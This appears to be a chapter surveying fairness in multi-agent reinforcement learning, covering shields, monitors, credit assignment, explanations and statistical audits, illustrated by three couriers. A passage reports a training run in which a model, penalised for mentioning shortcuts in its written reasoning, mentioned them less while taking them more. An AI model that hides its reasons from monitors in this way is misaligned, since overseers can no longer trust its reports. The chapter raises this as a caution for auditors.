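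These shields can switch suddenly from doing nothing to taking full control. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) instead describes shields that overrule decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the record gets further from the target. Suppose a dispatcher gives Ana 65% of the jobs that she and Ben both want, and the target is 50%. To hold her share at the target, the shield has to overturn about 23% of the decisions in her favour, or 15% of all decisions about these jobs, for as long as the dispatcher stays biased. A shield that keeps intervening at a steady rate is therefore a sign that the underlying policy needs fixing.

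Over 500 decisions, energy shields left an average gap in acceptance rates of 0.026, compared with 0.072 for dynamic shields, but energy shields intervened about 25 times and dynamic shields 6 times. The guarantees apply only after an initial period, because a share calculated from four decisions can't be close to every target. The guarantees are also weaker if the decision-maker changes over time, as agents that keep learning would.

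None of these tests involved a team of learning agents. Reassigning a job changes where two couriers will be for the rest of the evening, whereas rejecting one loan applicant doesn't change the next applicant. A shield for couriers would have to plan for these changes in position and measure fairness in earnings rather than in yes-or-no decisions.

### Monitors that raise an alarm

A *runtime monitor* checks the same stream of decisions without changing them. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool in which the user writes a fairness condition in a short formal language and gets a warning as soon as the data violate it. A firm could set it to warn when the proportions of men and women offered full shifts over the past month differ by more than 0.1. The user must state the groups, the period and the tolerance, so writing the monitor also exposes gaps in the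 specification. When data are scarce, the tool can pull early estimates towards an expected value to avoid false alarms.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes monitors that attach statistical error bounds to their verdicts on a system whose workings are hidden. According to *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a monitor can check fairness over a finite record without assumptions about how the system behaves, but it needs such assumptions to check fairness over an unlimited future.

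Baumeister and colleagues tried FairMon on the European Union's public database of content-moderation decisions, using the Google Play Store's entries for December 2025. Automated systems handled over 90% of the Italian and English cases throughout the month. For German, the figure often fell below 80% but rose to nearly 100% at weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suspect a shortage of human moderators, but they can't confirm this from these data because the database doesn't record who was on duty.

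## Explaining the roles a team has learned

A monitor can show that Chloe gets fewer station jobs than Ana without showing why. With a central arbitrator, auditors can at least inspect the rule that made the choice. Under decentralised execution no such rule exists, and an explanation usually has to account for a *role*, a lasting pattern in which one agent does one part of the work and leaves the rest to others. Teams often learn these roles without anyone having specified them.

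### Unequal roles from a shared reward

Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, trained three simulated pursuers to catch an evader. All three received the same reward for a capture, whoever made it, which helped them cooperate. These teams still caught the evader when moving at half its speed, whereas pursuers rewarded for their own captures did badly once they were no faster than the evader. But in the teams that shared the reward, one pursuer made most of the captures, because the other two had learned to herd the evader towards it. The three had identical abilities, and training alone determined which one became the capturer.

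Grupen and colleagues call a team fair if rewards are statistically independent of any sensitive attribute, which in their experiments is the agent's identity. They measure dependence by *mutual information*, or how much knowing the agent's identity reveals about its reward. Suppose one of three pursuers is picked at random. The mutual information between its identity and whether it made the capture is 0.92 bits if the same pursuer makes every capture, and zero if each makes a third of them.

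The measure also falls when the team often fails. If one pursuer makes every capture but the team succeeds in only one episode in ten, the mutual information is just 0.05 bits. Grupen and colleagues saw low scores for this reason when the pursuers were slow, so the score is hard to interpret without the success rate.

Their remedy is to give all the agents the same network parameters. The joint policy is then *equivariant*, meaning that if two pursuers swap positions, their actions swap too, so any role belongs to a position rather than an agent. They prove that this gives exact team fairness if the agents are alike in everything that affects performance and are equally likely to start in each other's positions. The second condition can easily fail in practice. If Chloe starts every shift from her home in the suburbs, an equivariant policy can give her the suburban jobs every night. The guarantee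 also covers only expected fairness, so one pursuer may still get all the reward from any single chase.

With identical networks, the capture rate dropped steeply once the pursuers' speed fell below 0.9 times the evader's. A softer version lets the networks differ but penalises differences between the agents' actions. It cost little at speeds of 0.8 or more, and below that, fairness became increasingly expensive. With the heaviest penalty, the team did worse than with identical networks. (The printed formula adds the penalty to an objective that training maximises, which would reward differences. Anyone who reuses it should check the sign.)

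Language-model agents can also develop distinct roles. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained seven of them to play CleanUp, a game in which agents eat apples and clean a river. The shared reward was the total number of apples eaten. Every agent used the same frozen language model with its own small set of trainable parameters, called an adapter, and chose from a short menu of options such as eating an apple or cleaning some dirt. In the run whose roles Mao and Perrault examined, three agents ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate nothing, and one hardly moved.

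Identical parameters would not have solved this problem. When all seven agents shared one adapter, they were equal, but the team averaged only 0.1 apples per episode, compared with 93 with private adapters.

The apple counts need checking because three eaters with 57 to 60 apples each would have about 175 in total, nearly twice the team's average of 93, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The counts may come from an unusually good episode. The division into eaters and cleaners is still clear, but nobody can calculate a Jain index for the team until the per-agent counts and the total come from the same episodes.

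In two other games from the same study, the team's total reward does not show the roles the agents learned. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, two agents delivered between six and seven soups per episode, but one of them chose to wait in 72% of its decisions. In Commons Harvest, roughly two of the seven agents harvested while the others held back, which kept some of the apple patches alive.

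### Why a role is hard to explain

Agent 4's policy shows that it tends to choose the river, which describes its role as a cleaner but doesn't explain it. Cleaning is worthwhile because agents 1, 3 and 6 eat the apples that grow, and they can keep eating because others clean. Agent 4 cleans because of how the policies interact, so studying any one of them separately will miss the cause.

The reward doesn't explain why agent 4 got this role either. In each training episode, the algorithm gave all seven agents' decisions the same score, based on the team's return. Mao and Perrault attribute the split in roles to the training seed, which determines which agent drifts towards which role. They checked the roles on only one seed, and with another seed agent 4 might have been an eater. Chance is therefore part of the explanation, which matters for fairness because agent 4 did not get the role through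 skill, need or anyone's decision.

Roles are also harder to explain when each agent observes only part of the map. An analyst who sees the full map might conclude that Ana's agent left the station because Ben was approaching, even though the agent could not observe Ben. An explanation of the agent's choice has to use only what that agent observed. To explain the outcome, the analyst also has to cover what the other two agents observed.

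The order of events may also be unclear, since decentralised agents need not share a clock. Each log gives the order of one agent's own actions, but the logs together may not show whether Ana left the station before Ben arrived. Ben filled a gap if she had already left, but he may have crowded her out if she was still there.

### Dividing credit with Shapley values

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a team's reward according to contribution. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time. Each agent's credit is the average change in the team's reward when it joins, taken over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the reward that a group $S$ earns and $N$ is the full team of $n$ agents, agent $i$'s credit is

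$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Suppose an eater and a cleaner produce 60 apples together and neither can produce any alone.

| | Eater | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Added if the eater joins first | 0 | 60 |
| Added if the cleaner joins first | 60 | 0 |
| Shapley credit | 30 | 30 |
| Apples eaten | 60 | 0 |

The credits are equal, although the payoffs are as unequal as they can be. The cleaner's credit of 30 shows that its payoff of zero was not due to idleness. Whether the cleaner is entitled to 30 apples depends on the fairness criterion. It is if the criterion entitles agents to what they contribute, but a criterion based on need could give apples to an agent that contributed nothing.

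Credit also depends on how easily others could do the same job. If the team has one cleaner and two eaters, and either eater could gather all 60 apples, the cleaner's credit is 40 and each eater's is 10, even though each eater might have eaten 30 apples.

In one kitchen from Mao and Perrault's cooking games, neither cook can finish a soup alone. The trained pair delivered 7.57 soups and each agent alone delivered none, so each would get credit for about 3.8. In another kitchen, where one agent mostly waited while the pair worked together, one agent delivered 4 soups working alone and the other delivered 2. If their joint total is 6.8 and the busier agent is the one that delivered 4, the credits are 4.4 and 2.4. The agent that mostly waited would then get over a third of the credit, partly for soups it could have made alone but didn't make as part of the team.

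Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, used Shapley values to assign credit to each agent in a team of learning agents. Three equally fast predators, trained on a shared reward, caught their prey at different rates, and their credits followed the same order. In a harvesting game with six agents, one agent had a credit close to zero and wandered around without picking any apples. When they removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450. This result is stronger evidence than the credit alone, because removing the agent could have shown that the explanation was wrong.

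An exact calculation needs the reward for every possible group of agents, and thirty agents can form over a billion groups. Heuillet and colleagues instead sample random groups and run each one with and without the agent in question. With 1,000 samples per agent, thirty agents would need 60,000 episodes. In the test with equally fast predators, sampled values were within about 5% of the exact ones.

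Heuillet and colleagues say that the values cannot explain a single run or a particular action. Each value is an average over many episodes, and episodes can differ for random reasons unrelated to the agent. For example, the values might show that Chloe's agent adds £35 to the team's earnings in an average shift, but they can't explain why she earned nothing on Tuesday.

Someone must also decide what an "absent" agent does. Heuillet and colleagues tried three substitutes: doing nothing, acting at random, and taking the actions of another agent in the group. In the harvesting game, the values from doing nothing and from taking another agent's actions differed by 73.1 reward units on average, while those from taking another agent's actions and from acting at random differed by only 20.5. They prefer doing nothing because the other two can cause damage, for example by stripping trees bare.

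Suppose a random substitute for the cleaner cleans enough to yield 20 apples, and a random substitute for the eater eats 4. If two substitutes together produce nothing, the credits change from 30 each to 38 for the eater and 22 for the cleaner, although neither agent has done anything differently. Retraining the remaining agent could change the credits again, since an eater left alone might learn to clean. Anyone reporting a Shapley value therefore needs to state what replaced the missing agent and whether the others could adapt.

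The same formula can divide credit among the things one agent observes. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish explaining why an agent acted from explaining what helped it perform well. In their example, an agent choosing between two routes through a city turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. The sign explains the turn but contributes nothing to performance, because the routes are equally short.

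They also show that Shapley values calculated from a value function explain neither an agent's actions nor its rewards. In a small grid where going north is always best, the method gives one of the agent's coordinates a credit of −0.5, even though knowing that coordinate never changes the agent's actions or rewards.

For a fairness claim, the relevant measure of performance is each beneficiary's payoff. Suppose Ana's agent uses a customer's postcode to choose between two £6 jobs, and its choice determines whether Ben or Chloe gets the other one. The postcode doesn't affect the team's total, so an analysis of the total would give it no credit, but an analysis of Chloe's earnings might give it a lot.

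### Summaries of who did what, and when

Shapley values don't show the order in which agents did the work. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise each episode as a *Hasse diagram*, a chart of tasks in which an arrow means that one task came before another. Each task is labelled with the agents that did it. The algorithm reads the agents' logs one by one, adds an arrow between each agent's consecutive tasks, merges tasks that several agents did together, and deletes any arrow that a longer path already implies. If the logs don't determine the order of two tasks, no path connects them.

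For example, suppose the couriers have a catering order. Ana collects the food, Ben collects the drinks, and then they set up the buffet together. Meanwhile Chloe delivers a parcel. The diagram has arrows from the food and the drinks to the buffet, and none to or from the parcel. From diagrams like this, the method answers three kinds of question:

- *When do Ana and Ben set up the buffet?* Both must take part, and the food and drinks must be collected. The parcel may also need to be delivered.
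- *Why don't they set it up when only the food has been collected?* The drinks must be collected, and the parcel may need to be delivered.
- *What happens after Ana collects the food?* The buffet is set up. The drinks may be collected and the parcel may be delivered.

The algorithm finds the conditions by comparing points where the task was done with points where it wasn't, across many simulated episodes, and looking for the shortest logical formula that separates them. It marks a condition as "may" if the order is unknown. Here the parcel has nothing to do with the buffet, so "may" reflects a gap in the logs rather than a possible cause. "Must" means only that the condition held in the episodes the algorithm examined.

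The diagrams are small, but each covers only one episode. In a search-and-rescue scenario with nine agents and seven tasks, each diagram had eight nodes, compared with 534 for a baseline that drew a separate graph for each agent and covered 100 episodes. All 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so even the "most frequent" one would represent a single episode. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the explanation of when a task happens had 153 conditions, all of them uncertain.

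Boggess and colleagues ran two user studies, recruiting participants through university mailing lists. Each participant used both the new method and a baseline, and the order varied between participants.

In the first study, 20 people saw summaries and answered questions such as which robots could do a task and whether one task must come before another. They answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the Hasse-based summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. They rated the Hasse-based summaries as more complete but not significantly better on the other six scales, including understanding and trust.

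In the second, 21 people used the written answers to predict what the robots would do. They answered two questions of each kind with each method and did significantly better with the new method on all three kinds, without taking longer. The average differences were very large, between 2.2 and 3.0 times their standard deviation. Some of this advantage probably came from the baseline's lack of uncertain conditions, which meant its answers could not show that a task might or might not happen. Participants also rated the new answers higher on all seven scales.

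These are good results for people who need to predict what a team of robots will do. Neither study asked participants to judge whether the work was fairly divided or to spot a wrong explanation.

### Finding the agent that mattered

*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents EMAI, a method for estimating how much each agent matters at each moment. EMAI trains a second team of "masking" agents. Each one watches a member of the original team and decides at every step whether to replace its action with a random one. The masking agents learn to replace as many actions as they can while keeping the team's reward close to its usual level. An agent is important at the moments when its actions are rarely masked. The method needs only a simulator in which to replace actions and black-box access to the policies.

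In a football game, EMAI picked out the player running with the ball, then the one who received and passed it on, and then the one who scored. To test such results, Chen and colleagues replaced the actions of the agent each method ranked most important and measured how much the reward changed. Across seven tasks, the change was 11% to 118% larger when EMAI chose the agent than when other methods did. In a survey of 36 people, 75% found EMAI's explanations closer to their intuition, and 58% thought it helped to identify flaws in a strategy. Matching intuition is the weaker test, because an explanation can fit what people expect and still be wrong.

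EMAI can also mislead in a fairness investigation. If any two of three cleaners can keep the river clean, the masking agents can disable the third without lowering the team's reward, and which cleaner looks unimportant may be arbitrary. The method also measures importance by the team's reward, so an action that moves a £10 job from Chloe to Ana counts as unimportant because the total is unchanged. A version for fairness would have to track the change in each courier's pay.

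When a team breaks down, the first agent to behave strangely may not be the source of the trouble. In one example from *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) attacked agent 3, but the first alarm came from agent 1. Their method raises an alarm when small changes in what an agent observes would have an unusually large effect on its policy. It then uses the networks that evaluated the agents in training to find whose actions were amplifying the problem and trace it back to its source. It identified the right agent in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the game and the training algorithm.

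For the couriers, this method could help if Chloe's earnings suddenly collapsed because Ana's agent was receiving faulty location data. It is less useful for explaining a role learned in training, because every agent is working as trained and there is no failure to trace. The method also needs access to the networks' internals and assumes that each failure has a single source. Shefin and colleagues tested it only on failures they had caused themselves.

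Another option is to use policies that people can read. Boggess and colleagues mention MAVIPER, a 2022 method that trains *decision trees*, which choose each action through a series of simple tests. A tree might show that Chloe's agent stays in the suburbs whenever no station job is visible, but someone would still need to explain how that rule fits with Ana's and Ben's. Beechey and colleagues note that a simpler model is often more limited in what it can represent than the opaque model it replaces.

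### Can an agent's written reasons be trusted?

Language-model agents can give reasons in plain English, but this doesn't always solve these difficulties, because the stated reasons may not justify the action. In the cooking game, the agents' replies have one line for the state of the kitchen and another for the chosen action. In one reply that Mao and Perrault print in full, the agent is holding an onion and both pots are empty. The agent gives the state as "cooking", although "empty" was one of the available answers, and then chooses to put the onion in a pot. The action was reasonable, but the description can't be what justified it.

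Training can make written reasons less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During this small run, which was not part of any production model, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the frequency of mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

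A firm could make the same mistake with fairness by penalising a dispatch agent whenever its reasoning mentions a customer's neighbourhood. The agent may learn to leave the neighbourhood out of its reasoning while still avoiding the area. Google cites its result as a reason not to penalise models' written reasoning. But even at the start of the run, the model didn't mention about one shortcut in nine, so written reasons can be incomplete even without a penalty.

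Written reasons are still useful as leads. An investigator should follow up when an agent writes that it avoided a neighbourhood. If the agent never mentions the neighbourhood, that is weak evidence that it played no part in the choice. A stronger test is to change the neighbourhood in the agent's input, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent's choice changes.

An agent also can't report some of the causes of its behavior. If agent 4 were asked why it cleans, it might answer that the river is dirty. That could be true, but it doesn't explain why agent 4 cleans while agent 3 eats. Part of the explanation is the training seed, which isn't in agent 4's input.

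### Helping a user and convincing an auditor

Suppose Chloe asks why she keeps getting suburban jobs, and the firm replies, "The other two couriers usually cover the station. Your agent may go there when one of them leaves." If this is accurate, it helps her decide where to start her shift. She needs a short explanation like this one, which covers her own situation and leaves out most of the system.

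An auditor might be checking whether the suburban role depends on where couriers live. The reply to Chloe doesn't address that, even if it is true. The auditor would want to know who gets the role in teams trained with different seeds, and what happens to each courier's pay when Chloe and Ana swap starting points. The firm would have to supply the episodes, the seeds and the rule for choosing which episodes to show. If every episode produces a different diagram, a firm that picks its own example can pick a flattering one. Even a fair sample can miss what the agents do in rare situations.

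The auditor can also test the explanation. If Chloe's agent stays in the suburbs because the other two cover the station, then moving Ana's agent away from the station in a simulator should sometimes make Chloe's agent go there. If it never does, the explanation is wrong, even if Chloe found it helpful.

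## Testing a policy for fairness

Even a correct explanation of Chloe's role does not show whether the division of work meets the firm's criterion. To test that, an auditor writes down the claim, the available access, the unit of evidence and the stopping rule before running the policy. Anyone who settles these points after seeing the results can usually find a version of the claim that passes.

### A claim that can fail

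The claim "the Jain index of weekly pay per logged hour is at least 0.9 in 95% of weeks" specifies the measure, the period, the threshold and how often the policy has to reach it. It leaves out which couriers and what kind of weeks count, which version of the policy it covers, and whether a logged hour includes waiting time. It also needs a rule for weeks in which a courier logs no hours and so has no hourly rate.

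The auditor should try the threshold on made-up figures first. If two couriers earn £12 an hour, the third can earn as little as £5.14 and the index still reaches 0.9. A firm that considers this unfair needs a higher threshold, or a minimum for each courier.

The claim states a condition that each week either meets or misses, and how often it must be met. Formal specification languages use the same structure. For example, *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) requires one agent in an apple-harvesting game to collect an apple and never get zapped, with a probability of at least 0.8. A small automaton reads each episode step by step and records whether the condition held, so nobody has to interpret the episode afterwards.

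### What each level of access can test

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Logs only | Recompute scores from past records | Any criterion based on recorded payoffs, for the period recorded |
| Queries | Give an agent an invented observation and read its action | Whether one choice depends on, say, a customer's neighbourhood |
| Simulator containing the policy | Run new episodes, move starting points, swap attributes or policies | How often the policy meets a criterion, counterfactual fairness, and envy estimated from swaps |
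| Parameters and training records | Retrain with new seeds, read the agents' internal values | Claims about the training method |

Some fairness tests can be run from logs alone. The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, for example, need only one long record. But logs can't show what Chloe would have earned if she had started at the station.

An agent with memory is harder to test with queries, because its choice also depends on what it has already seen. An auditor who invents a history may test the agent in a memory state it could never reach. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) train a classifier to screen out these unreachable states before estimating how often an agent misbehaves.

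### Episodes and seeds as evidence

A simulator that runs 100 shifts of 48 rounds with three couriers produces 14,400 choices but only 100 independent samples, because the results within a shift are related. If Ana takes the catering order, Ben and Chloe can't, and a wet evening raises everyone's earnings. Treating all the choices as independent would make the margin of error look 12 times smaller than it should be. The unit of evidence for a claim about a policy is therefore the episode. Since the claim above is weekly, each test episode has to be a whole simulated week.

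The sample size for a claim about a training method is the number of training seeds, because each seed produces one policy. Adalat and colleagues evaluate each method on 1,000 episodes for each of five seeds. This is enough to assess the five policies, but five is a small sample of the policies the method could produce. Even if all five had passed a fairness test, the 95% upper confidence bound on the method's rate of producing failing policies would be 45%.

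### How many episodes

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether two groups of couriers earn different amounts per shift. In each episode, the auditor subtracts one group's mean from the other's, so that conditions affecting both groups equally, such as rain, largely cancel out. If these differences have a standard deviation $\sigma$ and the smallest gap worth finding is $\Delta$, the number of independent episodes needed is about

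$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. With a standard deviation of £10, detecting a gap of £1 requires about 784 episodes, and a gap of 50p about 3,136. With only 50 episodes, the test would reliably detect only gaps of about £4 or more, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence of parity.

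An auditor can show with 95% confidence that a policy meets a condition in at least 95% of weeks by testing as few as 59 weeks, provided the policy passes in all of them. If the true rate were 95% or lower, the chance of 59 passes in a row would be at most $0.95^{59}$, which is just under 5%. Allowing one failure requires 93 weeks, and allowing two requires 124. The auditor has to choose the number of allowed failures before testing.

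Good policies often fail the 59-week test. A policy that meets the condition in 97% of weeks has only a 17% chance of passing, and one that meets it in 99% of weeks has a 55% chance, so failing the test does not prove a violation.

Adalat and colleagues use a general-purpose interval instead. After $n$ episodes, the true rate lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the observed rate with probability at least $1-\delta$. They certify the policy if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, refute it if the whole interval is below, and otherwise call the result inconclusive. For 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. In the harvesting game, the agent met its condition in 81.7% of episodes on average, but the result was inconclusive because the interval, 77.4% to 86.0%, included the required 80%. Certifying a single policy with that observed rate would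 take about 6,400 episodes. The interval also requires more data than necessary for rates near 100%. Certifying a rate of 95% takes 738 weeks without a failure, compared with 59 for the direct calculation.

Small tests are still common. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, runs ten episodes per task and warns that a 50% success rate then has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about single tasks, which cuts the margin to about 10 points. Statistical model checkers can choose the number of runs automatically. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) describes one, MultiVeStA, that treats the system as a black-box simulator and sets the number of runs by the accuracy required.

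Testing several claims raises the chance of a false certificate. If an auditor issues a separate certificate for each of three couriers, dividing the 5% risk among them raises the requirement from 59 clean weeks to 80, though the same weeks can be used for all three. After choosing among policies, such as the 25 versions of Fair-PPO, the auditor also needs new episodes to test the chosen one.

### Stopping early

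An auditor who runs an ordinary significance test every week and stops at the first significant result will have a false-positive rate above the stated 5%. Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) argues for using them in fairness audits because an auditor can monitor incoming data continuously and stop when the evidence is strong enough.

The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the hypothesis they want to disprove. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore reject the hypothesis as soon as the money reaches £20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) shows that this holds even if the auditor picks each new case based on earlier results.

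To certify the couriers' policy, the auditor bets against the hypothesis that at most 95% of weeks pass. One suitable bet multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, after each pass, and by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, after each failure. The stake reaches £20 after 73 passes in a row. A single failure along the way extends the audit to 113 weeks, but doesn't end it. (The 59-week test is the all-or-nothing version of this bet, which loses everything at the first failure.)

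The auditor can test for a violation at the same time by betting a second £1 stake against the hypothesis that at least 95% of weeks pass. The stake is multiplied by 0.84 after each pass and by 4 after each failure. If weeks 2, 5 and 7 fail, it reaches £32 and the auditor can reject the hypothesis after seven weeks.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) measured how many queries early stopping saves when the auditor can only query a classifier. The classifiers predicted whether people earned over $50,000, and the audit tested whether the gap between men and women exceeded 5 percentage points. After each query, the test divides the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting explanation with a gap above 5 points by the likelihood under the best-fitting explanation with a smaller gap. It rejects the classifier if the logarithm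 of this ratio rises above 2.77 and certifies it if the logarithm falls below −1.56. It stops without a decision after 4,000 queries or when the pool of test cases runs out.

The table shows results for one type of classifier, with 20 runs per audit. With the richer form of access, the auditor also sees *logits*, the raw scores the classifier uses to make its decisions.

| Dataset and criterion | True gap (points) | Mean queries, decisions only | Mean queries, logits | Correct verdicts, decisions only |
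|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, group parity | 17.2 | 191 | 77 | 100% |
| California, group parity | 9.2 | 2,349 | 708 | 75% |
| California, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 2,711 | 3,329 | 70% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 | 2,512 | 20% |

Finding a large violation took about 191 queries, compared with 4,000 for a test of fixed size. Close to the tolerance, the test still used fewer queries, but many audits reached no verdict. None of the runs in the table reached a wrong verdict, though the test wrongly rejected a different compliant classifier in 10% of runs. Pitsiorlas and colleagues present their stopping limits as working thresholds, which do not guarantee error rates as the betting tests do.

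Using logits reduced the number of queries in the California parity audit by more than two-thirds, but that audit tested the gap in average logits, which isn't the same as the gap in decisions. The fixed-size test in the last row was right every time, but it queried the full pool of 3,362 cases used to calculate the correct answer.

### Choosing what to query

An auditor can also use fewer queries by choosing them well. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a method for auditing a language model that scores texts. BAFA trains two small stand-in models that both roughly reproduce every score seen so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. It then queries the audited model on the texts where the two stand-ins disagree most, and repeats the process until the two gaps are close together.

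The gap here is the difference between groups in how well the model ranks positive examples above negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a hate-speech detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, BAFA estimated the gap to within 0.02 after 144 queries, while stratified sampling took 5,956. For GPT-4.1-mini, which matched biographies to occupations, BAFA took 340 queries and stratified sampling took 1,748. BAFA did worse than simple sampling for roughly the first 100 queries in that test, and the true gap fell outside its interval more often, because the stand-in models resembled GPT-4.1-mini less closely. In such cases, Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the interval as a working estimate without guaranteed coverage.

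Most of this saving doesn't carry over to couriers' agents. BAFA starts with a fixed pool of about 50,000 labelled texts, and scoring one text has no effect on the others. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) emphasises that a policy influences which situations it will encounter. If Ana's agent claims a different job at 6:05, all three couriers may see different jobs at 6:10. There is no fixed pool to sample from, and a single query doesn't reveal anyone's weekly pay, so the auditor has to run the whole week. A stand-in model would have to imitate all three agents and the town, and small errors early in the week could add up to a different division by the end.

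Auditors can choose which episodes to run. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) treats each starting state as a test case. Agents trained on a shared reward should estimate about the same return from the same state, so the paper's method, DisQ, runs an episode only if the agents' highest Q-values differ by more than a set amount. This check needs no simulation. In most set-ups across four games, the episodes DisQ selected had more failures than episodes found by random or genetic search alone.

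DisQ needs access to the agents' Q-values, assumes that the agents share a reward, and defines failure as a low team reward. But Ana's and Chloe's agents each maximise their own courier's fees, so their Q-values should differ even when nothing is wrong. A fairness auditor could use such differences to look for starting states where the Q-values predict very unequal returns. That might find bad weeks quickly, but the failure rate among weeks chosen this way would not measure how often ordinary weeks fail.

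### Checking every state instead of sampling

Sampling leaves some doubt because it never covers every way a week could go. *Model checking* removes that doubt for small systems. The auditor writes a mathematical model of the environment with every state and transition probability, and a program calculates the exact probability of an event.

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) applies model checking to trained agents that take turns. Starting from the first state, the program runs the policy to get its action, adds only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats. For a coin-collecting game with three agents on a four-by-four grid, the resulting model had about 200 states. It showed that the agents collide in 36% of games and that only the second agent is ever knocked out, with a probability of 0.001.

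Checking only the actions a policy takes saves a lot of memory. In a simple game of repeated choices, a program that covered every possible action handled 23 agents, with about 100 million states, but ran out of memory at 24. The policy-based method handled over 100 agents, although the trained policy reached only 100 states with 100 agents. The analysis of a full two-player Pokémon battle was still unfinished after 24 hours. The number of reachable states is a better guide to what is feasible than the number of agents.

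Newer tools can handle larger models. *ATL*AS* (2025) checks what groups of agents can bring about. It took over 27 hours on a model with nearly 500,000 states when it listed them one by one. A symbolic version, which represents many states at once, handled over 3 million in under an hour and a half. The couriers' town has more states than that, because three couriers on a 20-by-20 grid have 64 million combinations of positions, before counting any jobs.

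Checking fairness with a Jain index requires a model that includes each courier's earnings, and tracking earnings up to £100 in whole pounds multiplies the possible states by about a million. Gross's method makes fairness harder to check because it doesn't record which agent receives which reward. It also replaces a random policy with one that always takes the most probable action, so a policy that gives Ana a job with probability 51% and Chloe with 49% would appear to give it to Ana every time.

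Marzari and Marchesini avoid the growth in states by checking agents one at a time and judging the team by its worst agent. This works for a rule such as "no agent drives into a wall". But fairness depends on comparing agents, and three agents can each behave acceptably while dividing the work very unevenly.

The established tool PRISM-games can search for a fair joint strategy, but it works on a game model and doesn't check a trained policy. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) extended it to find the equilibrium with the smallest difference between players' payoffs. For three users sharing a radio channel, a model with 107,799 states, the search took just under two minutes. For five users and 1.8 million states, it hadn't finished after two hours, while the version that maximises total welfare took 82 minutes.

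Their example of three cars at a junction also shows levelling down. The equilibrium with the highest total gives the cars payoffs of 5, −5 and 5. The most equal equilibrium without a shared signal gives them about −9.3, −9.9 and −9.3, so every car is worse off. With a shared signal indicating whose turn it is, all three can get 0.

An exact answer also depends on an accurate model of the environment. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) partly addresses this problem for two-player games by accepting a range for each transition probability and calculating the worst case. For a system as large as the couriers', sampling from a simulator is still the practical choice.

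### An audit record for the couriers

This invented record uses the two betting tests described above.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The Jain index of Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's pay per logged hour is at least 0.9 in at least 95% of weeks |
| Policy | Version 14, from one training seed, which the firm froze before the audit |
| Measure | Fees minus fuel, divided by logged hours, including waiting time |
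| Weeks | Five shifts, all worked by all three couriers, with demand modelled on last year excluding December |
| Access | Simulator containing the policy, without parameters or training records |
| Unit of evidence | One simulated week, with environment seeds that the auditor drew after the freeze |
| Certify | First stake reaches £20 (multiply by 0.99/0.95 after a pass, 0.2 after a failure) |
| Reject | Second stake reaches £20 (multiply by 0.80/0.95 after a pass, 4 after a failure) |
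| Otherwise | Inconclusive after 300 weeks |
| Earlier tests | 40 weeks run by the firm, which the auditor did not count |
| Result | Certified after 153 weeks, with 151 passes and 2 failures; first stake £20.26 |
| Week 31 (failed) | Ana £12.40, Ben £11.80, Chloe £5.10; index 0.897 |
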